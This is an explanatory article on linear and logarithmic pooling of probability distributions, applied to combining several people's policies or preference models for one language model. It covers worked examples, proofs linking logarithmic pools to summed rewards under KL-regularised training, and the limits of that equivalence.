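# Linear and logarithmic pooling of policies and preference models

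## What are the two rules, and what do they pool?

Linear and logarithmic pooling are rules for combining several probability distributions into one. The linear rule averages the distributions, while the logarithmic rule multiplies them together, takes a root, and rescales the result to sum to one. Statisticians developed both rules to combine the forecasts of experts who disagree, and most of the theorems about the rules come from that work. The same arithmetic applies to a newer problem, in which several people want different things from one AI system. Each person's wishes are expressed as a probability distribution over what the system might do, and the system needs a single distribution to act on.

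### Policies and preference models

A policy is a probability distribution over the actions available in a situation. The main case is a language model, which assigns a probability to every reply it could write to a prompt and draws one according to those probabilities. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the text before it. The actions can be complete replies, as in Vojnović (2026), *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, or single tokens, as in Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. A developer could get one policy per person by training a separate copy of a model on each person's ratings of replies.

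A preference model gives the probability that a person chooses one option over others on a given menu, whereas a policy determines how the system acts. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual one for pairs, assigns each option a reward $r$ and makes the probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$ equal to $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$. In an example of Vojnović's, a reward gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. The Luce model extends this to larger menus. It gives each option a fixed positive strength, and the person chooses each option with probability proportional to its strength. Once the menu is fixed, policies and preference models are both probability distributions, so either rule can combine them.

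### The rules in symbols

Let person $i$ have the policy $\pi_i$, so that $\pi_i(a)$ is the probability of action $a$, and let $w_1,\dots,w_n$ be weights that are never negative and sum to one. The linear pool, also called a mixture, is

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(a)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(a).$$

The linear pool sums to one without renormalization. A system can sample from it without computing it by picking person $i$ with probability $w_i$ and then drawing an action from that person's policy. For this reason, Lee and colleagues equate linear pooling with a random dictatorship.

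The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean, rescaled:

$$\pi_{\log}(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i \pi_i(a)^{w_i},\qquad Z=\sum_{a'}\prod_i \pi_i(a')^{w_i}.$$

The name comes from taking logarithms of both sides, which turns the product into a weighted average of log probabilities, minus $\log Z$. The rule needs the normalising constant $Z$ because geometric means of probabilities generally sum to less than one. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*. At each action the geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means sum to exactly one, so $Z$ is at most one. If everyone has positive weight, $Z$ equals one only when all the policies are identical. $Z$ therefore also measures how far people's policies coincide, and when used this way it is called the overlap.

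$Z$ can be hard to compute. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023) list this among the method's known limitations in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*. For a language model's complete replies, the sum runs over more texts than any computer could enumerate, but for the next token it runs only over the vocabulary. The next-token pool is also easy to obtain from the models' logits, the raw scores a network produces before converting them into probabilities. Averaging the logits of several models and converting the result into probabilities gives exactly the logarithmic pool of their next-token distributions. If any person assigns an action zero probability, the pool does too, so the pool is undefined when every action has a zero from somebody.

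The third rule, the plain product, gives every policy a weight of one:

$$\pi_{\text{prod}}(a)\propto\prod_i \pi_i(a),$$

where $\propto$ means "equal up to a normalising constant". This is the original "product of experts" that Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, proposed for machine learning. Usage has since drifted, and Razafindralambo and colleagues are among those who apply the name to the geometric mean as well. The two behave differently. If two people have the same policy, the logarithmic pool returns that policy unchanged, whereas the plain product returns a more extreme version of it.

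### Two people and three actions

Suppose two people share a writing assistant, and one asks it to comment on a draft. Action A is a blunt critique, B is warm praise, and C is a gentle critique. Person 1 leans towards bluntness and person 2 towards praise. With equal weights, the rules give the following.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Person 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
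| Linear pool | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Geometric mean, before rescaling | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Plain product | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The linear pool gives A the average of 0.64 and 0.04, which is 0.34, and gives C 0.32. The logarithmic pool starts with the geometric means, which are $\sqrt{0.64\times0.04}=0.16$ for A and $\sqrt{0.32\times0.32}=0.32$ for C. The three geometric means sum to 0.64, which is the overlap, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The plain product skips the square root, giving unscaled values of 0.0256, 0.0256 and 0.1024, so C is four times as likely as A instead of twice as likely.

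From the same two policies, the linear pool makes C the least likely action and the logarithmic pool makes it the most likely, because the linear pool compares probabilities by their differences and the logarithmic pool by their ratios. Person 1 gives A 0.32 more than C, and person 2 gives A 0.28 less than C, so the differences nearly cancel and the linear pool puts A slightly ahead. The ratios don't come close to cancelling, since person 1 makes A twice as likely as C while person 2 makes C eight times as likely as A. The logarithmic pool multiplies the ratios 2 and 1/8 and takes the square root, which makes A half as likely as C. More generally, two numbers with a given average have their largest geometric mean when they are equal. Compared with linear pooling, logarithmic pooling therefore raises an action with even support relative to one that one person likes and the other nearly excludes.

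Razafindralambo and colleagues compare a mixture to a logical "OR" and a product to a logical "AND", because a mixture keeps whatever is probable under any one distribution, while a product concentrates on what is probable under all of them. In the example, both people give C a probability of 0.32, but the logarithmic pool, the "AND", gives it 0.50. A linear pool can't raise C above both people's probabilities, because an average never exceeds its largest input. Here C is a gently worded critique, which looks like a real compromise, so the extra probability seems welcome. It would be much less welcome if C were an evasive reply that neither person much minded, though the arithmetic would be the same.

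### Rewards, temperature and the reference policy

The numbers in the example are less arbitrary than they look. Much of the theory assumes that a person's policy is a Boltzmann policy, one whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of reward times a number called the inverse temperature:

$$\pi(a)\propto e^{\lambda r(a)}.$$

The inverse temperature $\lambda$ sets how sharply the policy favours actions with higher reward. At zero, every action is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows, nearly all the probability moves to the best action. For example, suppose person 1 has rewards 4, 0 and 3 for actions A, B and C, and person 2 has rewards 0, 4 and 3. Setting $\lambda=\ln 2$, about 0.69, makes each exponential a power of two. Person 1's exponentials are 16, 1 and 8, and dividing by their sum, 25, gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.04 and 0.32. Doubling $\lambda$ changes these to about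 0.80, 0.003 and 0.20.

A person's Boltzmann policy determines only the product of their reward and inverse temperature. Doubling every reward and halving the inverse temperature would leave the probabilities unchanged. This ambiguity matters for pooling because multiplying the probabilities of Boltzmann policies amounts to adding people's rewards, each scaled by that person's inverse temperature.

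Language models complicate the picture, since their training does not begin from equal probabilities. Developers start from a reference policy, typically an earlier version of the model, and train for higher reward while penalising departures from that starting point. The penalty is usually a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

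The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same and large when $p$ puts probability where $q$ has very little. It also depends on the order of $p$ and $q$. With natural logarithms, the divergence of person 1's policy from the linear pool in the example is about 0.32. The divergence of the linear pool from person 1's policy is about 0.51, because the pool gives B a probability of 0.34 and person 1 gives it only 0.04.

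If training maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the best policy has a closed form, which Vojnović calls the Gibbs policy:

$$\pi(a)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is a temperature (the inverse temperature is $1/\beta$), so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its reference. If the reference is uniform, the formula reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann policy. Otherwise, a person's policy depends on both that person's rewards and the reference model's probabilities. A reply can therefore have a low probability because the person dislikes it, or merely because the reference model rarely produces replies like it.

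### Rules made for beliefs

Both rules were originally meant for combining people's probability judgements. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the linear rule to Mervyn Stone's work of 1961 "or even Laplace". Stone considered a group that has to make a joint decision, and assumed that its members share the same preferences over results and disagree only about the probabilities of the relevant facts. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) credits the logarithmic pool to Peter Hammond, and statisticians established many of its properties in the 1980s. The standard review of that period, by Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, concerns experts who are uncertain about some quantity, though it also touches on group decisions. Hinton observed that statisticians had looked for the best weights for experts whose models already existed.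 He proposed training the models together instead, so that each could specialise. For example, one might check that the tenses in a sentence agree, and another that the verb agrees with its subject.

Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2024) gives a typical problem from this literature. Three epidemiologists put the chance that polio will be eradicated by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. With equal weights, the linear pool is 50%. The geometric means for "eradicated" and "not eradicated" are about 0.438 and 0.458, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a logarithmic pool of about 49%, so the two rules barely differ here. They differ much more when experts nearly exclude different possibilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a puzzle about a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert nearly rules out the first bed, and another nearly rules out the second.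 The linear pool gives the third bed a probability of about 50%, and the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%.

For the monster, 95% is clearly the more sensible answer if each expert had good grounds for ruling out a bed. The monster has an actual location, which the pool estimates. A policy, by contrast, expresses what someone wants done, so no fact about the world makes person 1's 0.64 correct or person 2's 0.04 mistaken. Vojnović makes the same distinction between the older work on beliefs and the pooling of preferences, where "there is no ground truth" to estimate. The theorems still hold for preferences because they are about probability distributions, whatever those represent, but the reasons for wanting a rule with a given property may no longer apply.

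Weights on policies need a different basis from weights on beliefs. Carvalho and colleagues treat an expert's weight as a measure of reliability and show how to learn it from data. Past outcomes can't show that one person's wishes are more accurate than another's, so weights on policies have to come from somewhere else, such as a principle of equal say or an agreement about who has a stake in the decision. Dietrich and List distinguish between pooling to track the truth and pooling to represent a group's members fairly. In their view, linear pooling can be justified as fair representation but not as a way to track the truth. The justification from fair representation carries over to policies more or less directly.

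The plain product loses more, because its best argument concerns experts with separate private evidence. Dietrich and List argue that if several experts start from a much lower estimate and independent evidence raises each of them to 90%, the group should end up above 90%, since together they know more than any one of them does. But if several people each want an assistant to answer formally 90% of the time, their agreement is no obvious reason for it to answer formally 99% of the time.

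Lee and colleagues connect the two subjects by modelling a goal as a probability distribution over outcomes and treating the logarithm of each outcome's probability as its utility to the agent. An agent that likes cats, for example, gives high probability to petting one. Lee and colleagues defend this choice of utility by pointing out that language models learn by maximising the log probability of text. That is a fair description of the training but a weaker account of what a person wants, since text can be improbable without anyone objecting to it.

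Whether a pool should give the gentle critique more probability than either person does depends on why each person's policy is spread out. Person 1 might give it 0.32 because they like variety and want gentleness about a third of the time. A pool that delivers it half the time would then give both people more of it than either asked for. Person 1 might instead think the gentle critique is almost as good as the blunt one and choose between them imprecisely. Then there is a decent case for raising its probability, since person 2 rates it almost as highly as praise.

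## When does multiplying policies amount to adding rewards?

When people's policies are Boltzmann policies, their logarithmic pool is exactly the Boltzmann policy for the weighted sum of their rewards, and a system can compute it from the policies without knowing anyone's rewards. This is why the logarithmic pool made the gentle critique the most likely action in the writing-assistant example. Both people give the gentle critique a reward of 3, so its average is 3, while the blunt critique and the praise average 2 each.

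### The proof

Let person $i$ have reward $r_i$ and inverse temperature $\lambda_i$, so that

$$\pi_i(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda_i r_i(a)}}{Z_i},\qquad Z_i=\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda_i r_i(a')}.$$

Raise each policy to the power $w_i$ and multiply. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which gives

$$\prod_i\pi_i(a)^{w_i}=\frac{e^{\sum_i w_i\lambda_i r_i(a)}}{\prod_i Z_i^{w_i}}.$$

The denominator is one number, the same for every action. The last step of logarithmic pooling divides by the sum of these expressions over all actions, and that sum contains the same denominator, so it cancels:

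$$\pi_{\log}(a)=\frac{e^{\sum_i w_i\lambda_i r_i(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\sum_i w_i\lambda_i r_i(a')}}.$$

If everyone has a Boltzmann policy with the same inverse temperature $\lambda$, the logarithmic pool of their policies is the Boltzmann policy with inverse temperature $\lambda$ for the weighted average of their rewards. If the inverse temperatures differ, the rewards of people with higher inverse temperatures get more weight.

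We can check this on the example by setting the reward of the gentle critique C to zero, so that each other reward is the log of that option's probability divided by C's. Person 1's rewards are $\ln(0.64/0.32)=0.693$ for A and $\ln(0.04/0.32)=-2.079$ for B, or (0.693, −2.079, 0) in full. Person 2's are (−2.079, 0.693, 0). The averages are (−0.693, −0.693, 0), their exponentials are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and dividing by the sum of 2 recovers (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). The plain product adds the rewards instead of averaging them. With two people, this doubles the inverse temperature, which is why it gave C a probability of 2/3.

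### What a policy reveals about the rewards behind it

The example began with rewards of 4, 0 and 3 for person 1, and the check used 0.693, −2.079 and 0. Both sets lead to the same pool, because a Boltzmann policy depends on rewards only through

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\lambda\,\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr).$$

Adding 100 to all of person 1's rewards multiplies every exponential and $Z_1$ by $e^{100\lambda}$, so neither person 1's policy nor the pool changes. Someone who likes every reply therefore has no more influence on the pool than someone who dislikes every reply, if the gaps between their rewards are the same. This is convenient for adding rewards, since only the gaps affect which action has the highest sum. A rule that gives priority to whoever is worst off would also need the reward levels, which the policies alone don't determine.

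We can't infer the unit of reward from a policy either, as Pitis (2026) notes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. A person with strong preferences who chooses erratically can have the same policy as a person with mild preferences who chooses consistently. The pool adds up values of $\lambda r$, so we can call the result a sum of people's welfare only if we also assume that one unit of $\lambda r$ is the same amount of welfare for everyone.

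Most of what a policy reveals about rewards comes from its randomness. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what different kinds of behaviour reveal about rewards, given unlimited data. Applied to a single decision, their theorems mean that a Boltzmann policy with a known inverse temperature determines the rewards up to an added constant, whereas a policy that always takes the best action reveals only which action is best. If person 1 always chose the blunt critique, nobody could tell from those choices whether the gentle one was almost as good or much worse in their view. Skalse and colleagues caution that inferring rewards from noise relies heavily on the noise having the assumed form, and that people are rarely exactly Boltzmann.

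Adding a constant to the reward is also safe only in some cases. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points to every step leaves the usual preference model's predictions unchanged for any two path segments of the same length. But the agent now gains a point per step, so its best plan is never to reach the goal. Similarly, adding a constant to a language model's reward for each token would favour longer replies, but adding one to the reward for a whole reply does no harm.

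### Policies trained from a shared reference

Write the Gibbs policy as $\pi^*(a)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}/Z$. Rearranging the training objective shows why it is the best policy under a KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\ln Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence on the right is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so only $\pi^*$ maximises the objective. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. The rearrangement also shows that using another policy $\pi$ lowers the objective by $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$.

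Now suppose that everyone's policy started from the same reference with the same $\beta$. Their weighted product is

$$\prod_i\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r_i(a)/\beta}\right)^{w_i}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{\sum_i w_i}\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(a)/\beta}.$$

The weights sum to one, so the reference policy appears exactly once in the product. After rescaling, the product is the policy that training on the weighted average reward would have produced. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) gives the result in this form and identifies the product as the logarithmic opinion pool.

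In the plain product of $N$ policies, the reference appears $N$ times. Suppose ten people are indifferent between two replies, and the reference policy makes one of them twice as likely as the other. Each person's policy keeps that ratio of 2, and so does the logarithmic pool. The plain product raises it to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, although nobody has expressed any preference. The remedy is to divide out the reference $N-1$ times:

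$$\pi(a)\propto\frac{\prod_i\pi_i(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{N-1}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\prod_i\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

Each factor on the right is one person's departure from the shared reference policy. The corrected product still adds the rewards instead of averaging them, so it moves further from the reference than the logarithmic pool. The corrected product is the best policy for the average reward when the penalty is $\beta/N$.

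### Combining trained models

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, turned this result into a practical method. They trained one model for each objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, all from the same reference policy. They then combined the models' probabilities during text generation, using whatever weights a user wanted. Training on the weighted reward directly would require a new model for every choice of weights. Their weights represent one user's trade-off between objectives, but the same algebra applies when the weights determine how much each person in a group counts.

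With three objectives weighted equally, the method achieved 12.8% more overall reward than averaging the models' parameters. Comparing it with a model retrained on the weighted reward is a harder test, because the product is supposed to reproduce that model. The combined models generally did better than the retrained one at summarising Reddit posts, and worse at balancing harmlessness against humour. These comparisons are only a rough check on the theorem, which concerns reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference. Shi and colleagues' method picks the highest-scoring token at each step instead of sampling, so they could not measure how far it departed.

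Weights can also be negative, provided the total is still one, and a negative weight steers the system away from the corresponding reward. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, changing the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (5, −4) lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88. A policy trained to serve someone's wishes can therefore also be used to steer a system against those wishes.

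Later work has extended the method. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. Each step draws from a Gaussian distribution, and a weighted product of Gaussians is another Gaussian whose mean and variance have simple formulas, so the normalising constant poses no difficulty. Instead of training a separate policy for each objective, *MATO* (2026) prompts one model with each objective in turn and multiplies the resulting distributions, along with one prompted with all the objectives to keep the output stable. Because those distributions don't come from training on the separate rewards, the equivalence does not establish what their product maximises. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) pool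 across people instead of objectives. Each person reports a probability distribution over answers, and the paper shows that its rule for pooling these reports is equivalent to aggregating rewards if people choose according to a Luce model.

### Where the equivalence breaks

The proof assumes Boltzmann policies, a single decision, a reference policy that everyone shares, and probabilities that are all positive.

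Any policy with positive probabilities over a fixed menu is the Boltzmann policy for some reward, such as $\ln\pi(a)$. The Boltzmann assumption therefore restricts the policy only if "reward" means something independent of it, such as how much the person values each action. Suppose the two people in the example keep their rewards but choose differently. Each takes their favourite action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. Person 1's policy is then about (0.933, 0.033, 0.033), and person 2's is (0.033, 0.933, 0.033). Their logarithmic pool gives A and B about 0.46 each and C only 0.09, although C still has the highest average reward. C is a close second for both people, but each policy gives it the same probability as that person's last choice, so multiplying the policies can't recover the difference. However the policies arose, their logarithmic pool still has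 the smallest weighted average KL divergence to them, as Kurennoy and colleagues note.

Deterministic policies are worse still. Shi and colleagues give an example with four replies, in which reply 1 is best for one objective and reply 2 is best for the other. Each scores 1 on the objective it is best for and −1 on the other, so it averages zero. Of the two remaining replies, one scores 1/2 on both objectives and the other scores zero on both. Without a penalty, each objective's optimal policy always picks the best reply for that objective, so neither policy depends on which remaining reply scores 1/2. A method that works only from these policies therefore cannot reliably find that reply. Shi and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, and that the same problem arises under penalties that let a policy give an action zero probability, such as total variation.

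The direction of the KL divergence matters too. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) also studies training that penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The optimal policy is then $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/(c-r(a))$, where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Reward enters through a reciprocal, so adding rewards means averaging the ratios $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_i$, and the logarithmic pool no longer gives the optimal policy for the combined reward.

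Real training only approximates the best policy, but small errors do limited damage. Suppose that in every person's policy, every reply's log probability is within $L$ of its ideal value. The weighted average of the logs is then off by at most $L$, and rescaling can add at most another $L$. The pool's divergence from its target is therefore at most $2L$, and the loss is at most $2\beta L$. Shi and colleagues prove a similar bound. The condition is hard to meet for every reply, because a model rarely produces replies that its person dislikes, so training gives little information about exactly how unlikely they should be. The model can still serve that person well, but its errors on those replies carry over into the pool, and someone else may want those replies.

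If people's policies started from different references, the pool combines the references as well as the rewards:

$$\pi_{\log}(a)\propto\left(\prod_i\pi_{\text{ref},i}(a)^{w_i}\right)e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(a)/\beta}.$$

Aminian and colleagues prove that this is the exact optimum for the weighted reward when the penalty is the weighted average of the divergences from all the references. A version of the result therefore still holds, but quirks of the starting models now affect the outcome as if they were preferences. Suppose two people don't care whether replies are in French or English, but the ratio of French to English replies is a hundred times lower in person 1's starting model than in person 2's. With equal weights, the pool's ratio is ten times lower than that of person 2's model. There is also little evidence on combining many references. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models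 for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) notes that Aminian and colleagues' experiments used only two.

Shi and colleagues also combined two larger models tuned on preference data with a smaller one that had learned coding from example answers, which is well outside the theorem's assumptions. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, it scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models alone. Multiplying such models can work, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to work at any particular weights.

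When a system makes several decisions in a row, the proof applies to the whole sequence treated as one action. Multiplying the policies one step at a time generally gives a different result.

A finite reward can't reduce a nonzero reference probability to exactly zero. If person 1's policy gives zero probability to an action that the shared reference allows, that zero acts in the pool as an infinitely negative reward, which no finite reward from anyone else can offset. The zero may not reflect person 1's wishes, because software often discards unlikely tokens before sampling. If the reference gives an action zero probability, everyone's policy does too, and the equivalence holds over the remaining actions.

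### How natural is the Boltzmann form?

Pitis asks which principles would single out the Boltzmann policy. Suppose there are at least three actions, and the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the gap between their values. This is a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding another option to the menu doesn't change how often someone picks tea relative to coffee. Write the ratio as $\psi(d)$ for a gap of $d$. The ratio of $a$ to $b$ times the ratio of $b$ to $c$ must equal the ratio of $a$ to $c$, so

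$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)=\psi(d_1+d_2).$$

If better actions always get higher probability, the only solutions are exponentials, $\psi(d)=e^{\lambda d}$ with $\lambda>0$, and the policy must be Boltzmann. The psychologist Duncan Luce made this part of the argument in 1959. Pitis adds axioms about the value of having a choice and uses them to derive the bonus for randomness that many training methods include. With only two actions, there is no third ratio to constrain $\psi$, so many other formulas satisfy the same principles. Developers usually learn people's rewards from comparisons between two replies, so the exponential form is an extra assumption there.

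Pitis offers the axioms as a guide to how an agent should choose, whereas Luce wanted to describe how people actually choose. For policies from KL-penalised training, the form follows from the training objective, and the practical question is how close training came to its optimum. For policies estimated from people's choices, the axioms would have to be true of those people, which is much less certain.

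A sensible person can violate them. In one of Pitis's examples, option $a$ is worth 2 or 5, option $b$ is worth 0 or 4, and each value is equally likely. The person imagines one possible value for each option and picks the option with the highest. Option $a$ wins in three of the four cases, so it is three times as likely to be chosen as $b$. With a third option $c$ that is always worth 3, $a$ wins in two cases and $b$ and $c$ win in one each, so $a$ is only twice as likely to be chosen as $b$. Rewards inferred from this person's choices would therefore depend on which options are available, and so would the sum of rewards that the logarithmic pool corresponds to.

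Near-duplicates are a more serious problem for language models. Pitis imagines eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A Boltzmann policy gives each reply the same probability, so the paraphrases together get about 91%. If two people both have this policy, their logarithmic pool is the same policy. Training from a reference policy changes this somewhat, because equal rewards then leave the reference's probabilities unchanged. If the reference gave the ten paraphrases half the probability in total, they would keep half.

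## What does a mixture of policies optimise, and who does better under it?

The logarithmic pool of Boltzmann policies adds up people's rewards, while the linear pool divides the system's actions among them. The linear pool is the policy that best covers what everyone would have done, as measured by KL divergence. People can get more or less reward from it than from the logarithmic pool, depending on their preferences.

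### A lottery over people

Since the linear pool amounts to drawing person $j$ with probability $w_j$ and letting their policy act, person $i$'s expected reward is a weighted average of what each policy would bring them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{lin}}}[r_i]=\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_j}[r_i].$$

In the writing-assistant example, person 1's rewards for A, B and C are 4, 0 and 3. They get 3.52 on average from their own policy and 1.12 from person 2's, so an equal lottery gives them 2.32. If we measure each person's rewards relative to their worst action, so that none is negative, the lottery also guarantees someone with half the weight at least half of what their own policy would give them. The logarithmic pool doesn't guarantee this minimum, because another person can remove almost any action by giving it a near-zero probability.

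A mixture gives everyone a share of the outcomes, but no single outcome has to be a compromise. If both people always chose their favourite, the mixture would be half blunt critiques and half praise, worth 2 on average to each person. It would never produce the gentle critique, which is worth 3 to both. In the original example, the gentle critique appears 32% of the time only because each person's own policy picks it that often. Over many drafts, an even lottery uses each person's policy about half the time. If there is only one decision, one person may get their favourite and the other their worst action, and the lottery is fair only in that both had an equal chance of being drawn.

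The result also depends on how much text each draw decides. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) averaged the next-token distributions of models representing two advertisers, which amounts to a new lottery between the models for every token. For an airline and a resort, this produced single ads that promoted both. For two rivals, Beta Resort and Gamma Hotel, roughly equal weights produced ads for a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", which neither advertiser had asked for. A lottery over whole replies would have named one of the two correctly.

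### Which distance each pool minimises

Suppose we want one policy $q$ that is as close as possible to everyone's. KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so we can minimise either of two sums of divergences, and each gives a different pool.

Start with the person first. For any $q$,

$$\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{q(a)}=\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\pi_{\text{lin}}(a)}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{lin}}(a)}{q(a)}.$$

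Multiply by $w_i\pi_i(a)$ and sum over people and actions. In the last term, $\sum_i w_i\pi_i(a)$ is just $\pi_{\text{lin}}(a)$, so

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,q)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_{\text{lin}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{lin}}\,\|\,q).$$

Only the last divergence depends on $q$, and it is zero only when $q$ is the linear pool.

Now put the pool first. Since the weights sum to one,

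$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_i)=\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\prod_i\pi_i(a)^{w_i}}=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\log})-\log Z.$$

The second step holds because the product in the denominator equals $Z\,\pi_{\log}(a)$. The minimum is at the logarithmic pool, and its value is minus the log of the overlap. Lee and colleagues prove both results. They call the pool-first order "forward", while most machine-learning papers use that word for the person-first order.

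The person-first divergence averages over the actions that the person would take. The penalty grows without limit as the pool's probability for any of those actions approaches zero. The best policy therefore gives some probability to everyone's favourite actions, including those that nobody else likes. The pool-first divergence averages over the actions that the pool would take. It heavily penalises actions that a person would be very unlikely to take, but it doesn't directly penalise dropping someone's favourite. The best policy therefore concentrates on actions that everyone would be reasonably likely to take.

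In the writing-assistant example, the divergences are the same for both people by symmetry:

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| KL(person, pool) | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| KL(pool, person) | 0.51 | 0.45 |

We can also read the two divergences as different ideas of doing well. Let $H(q)=-\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$ be the entropy of $q$, which measures how random it is. Then

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_i)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log\pi_i]+H(q).$$

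For a Boltzmann policy, $\log\pi_i$ is the reward times the inverse temperature, up to a constant, so the logarithmic pool maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. By contrast, $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,q)$ equals $\sum_a\pi_i(a)\log q(a)$ plus a constant. This rises as the pool puts more probability on the actions the person would have taken, with diminishing returns for each action. It gives no direct credit for a good second choice that the person rarely picks.

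Dütting and colleagues connect the two sums to two ways of training one model for everyone. Training on everyone's example replies together gives the linear pool, with each person weighted by their share of the data, provided that everyone's examples cover the same prompts in the same proportions and training reaches its optimum. Training on the weighted average of people's rewards gives the logarithmic pool, as we have seen. So a developer who merges people's example replies is choosing a mixture, perhaps without noticing.

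Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, describe the logarithmic pool of experts' forecasts as the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement in log loss over trusting a random expert. (Log loss is minus the log of the probability given to what happened.) The improvement is $-\log Z$ whatever the outcome, or about 0.45 in the example. This is a reason to use the pool for forecasting, but it does not apply when the system itself chooses the reply, because there is no independent event to score the reply against.

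### A family from the minimum to the maximum

The two pools belong to a family that Park and colleagues define with one parameter, $\alpha$. For $N$ people with equal weights, it is

$$\pi_\alpha(a)\propto\left(\frac1N\sum_i\pi_i(a)^\alpha\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

with the geometric mean at $\alpha=0$. Park and colleagues match each rule to a way of combining rewards:

$$R_\alpha(a)=\frac1\alpha\log\left(\frac1N\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i(a)}\right).$$

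Here the rewards already include the inverse temperature. At $\alpha=0$ the formula becomes the ordinary average. At $\alpha=1$ it is the "log-mean-exp", which lies between the average and the highest reward. In the writing-assistant example, the family gives these policies:

| $\alpha$ | Pool takes, for each action | A (blunt) | B (praise) | C (gentle) | Matching combination of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
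| $-\infty$ | minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | lowest |
| $-1$ | harmonic mean | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 | between lowest and average |
| 0 | geometric mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | average |
| 1 | average | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | log-mean-exp |
| $\infty$ | maximum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | highest |

They also show that each rule minimises the total of a divergence that depends on $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the divergence becomes KL(person, pool), which gives the result for the linear pool.

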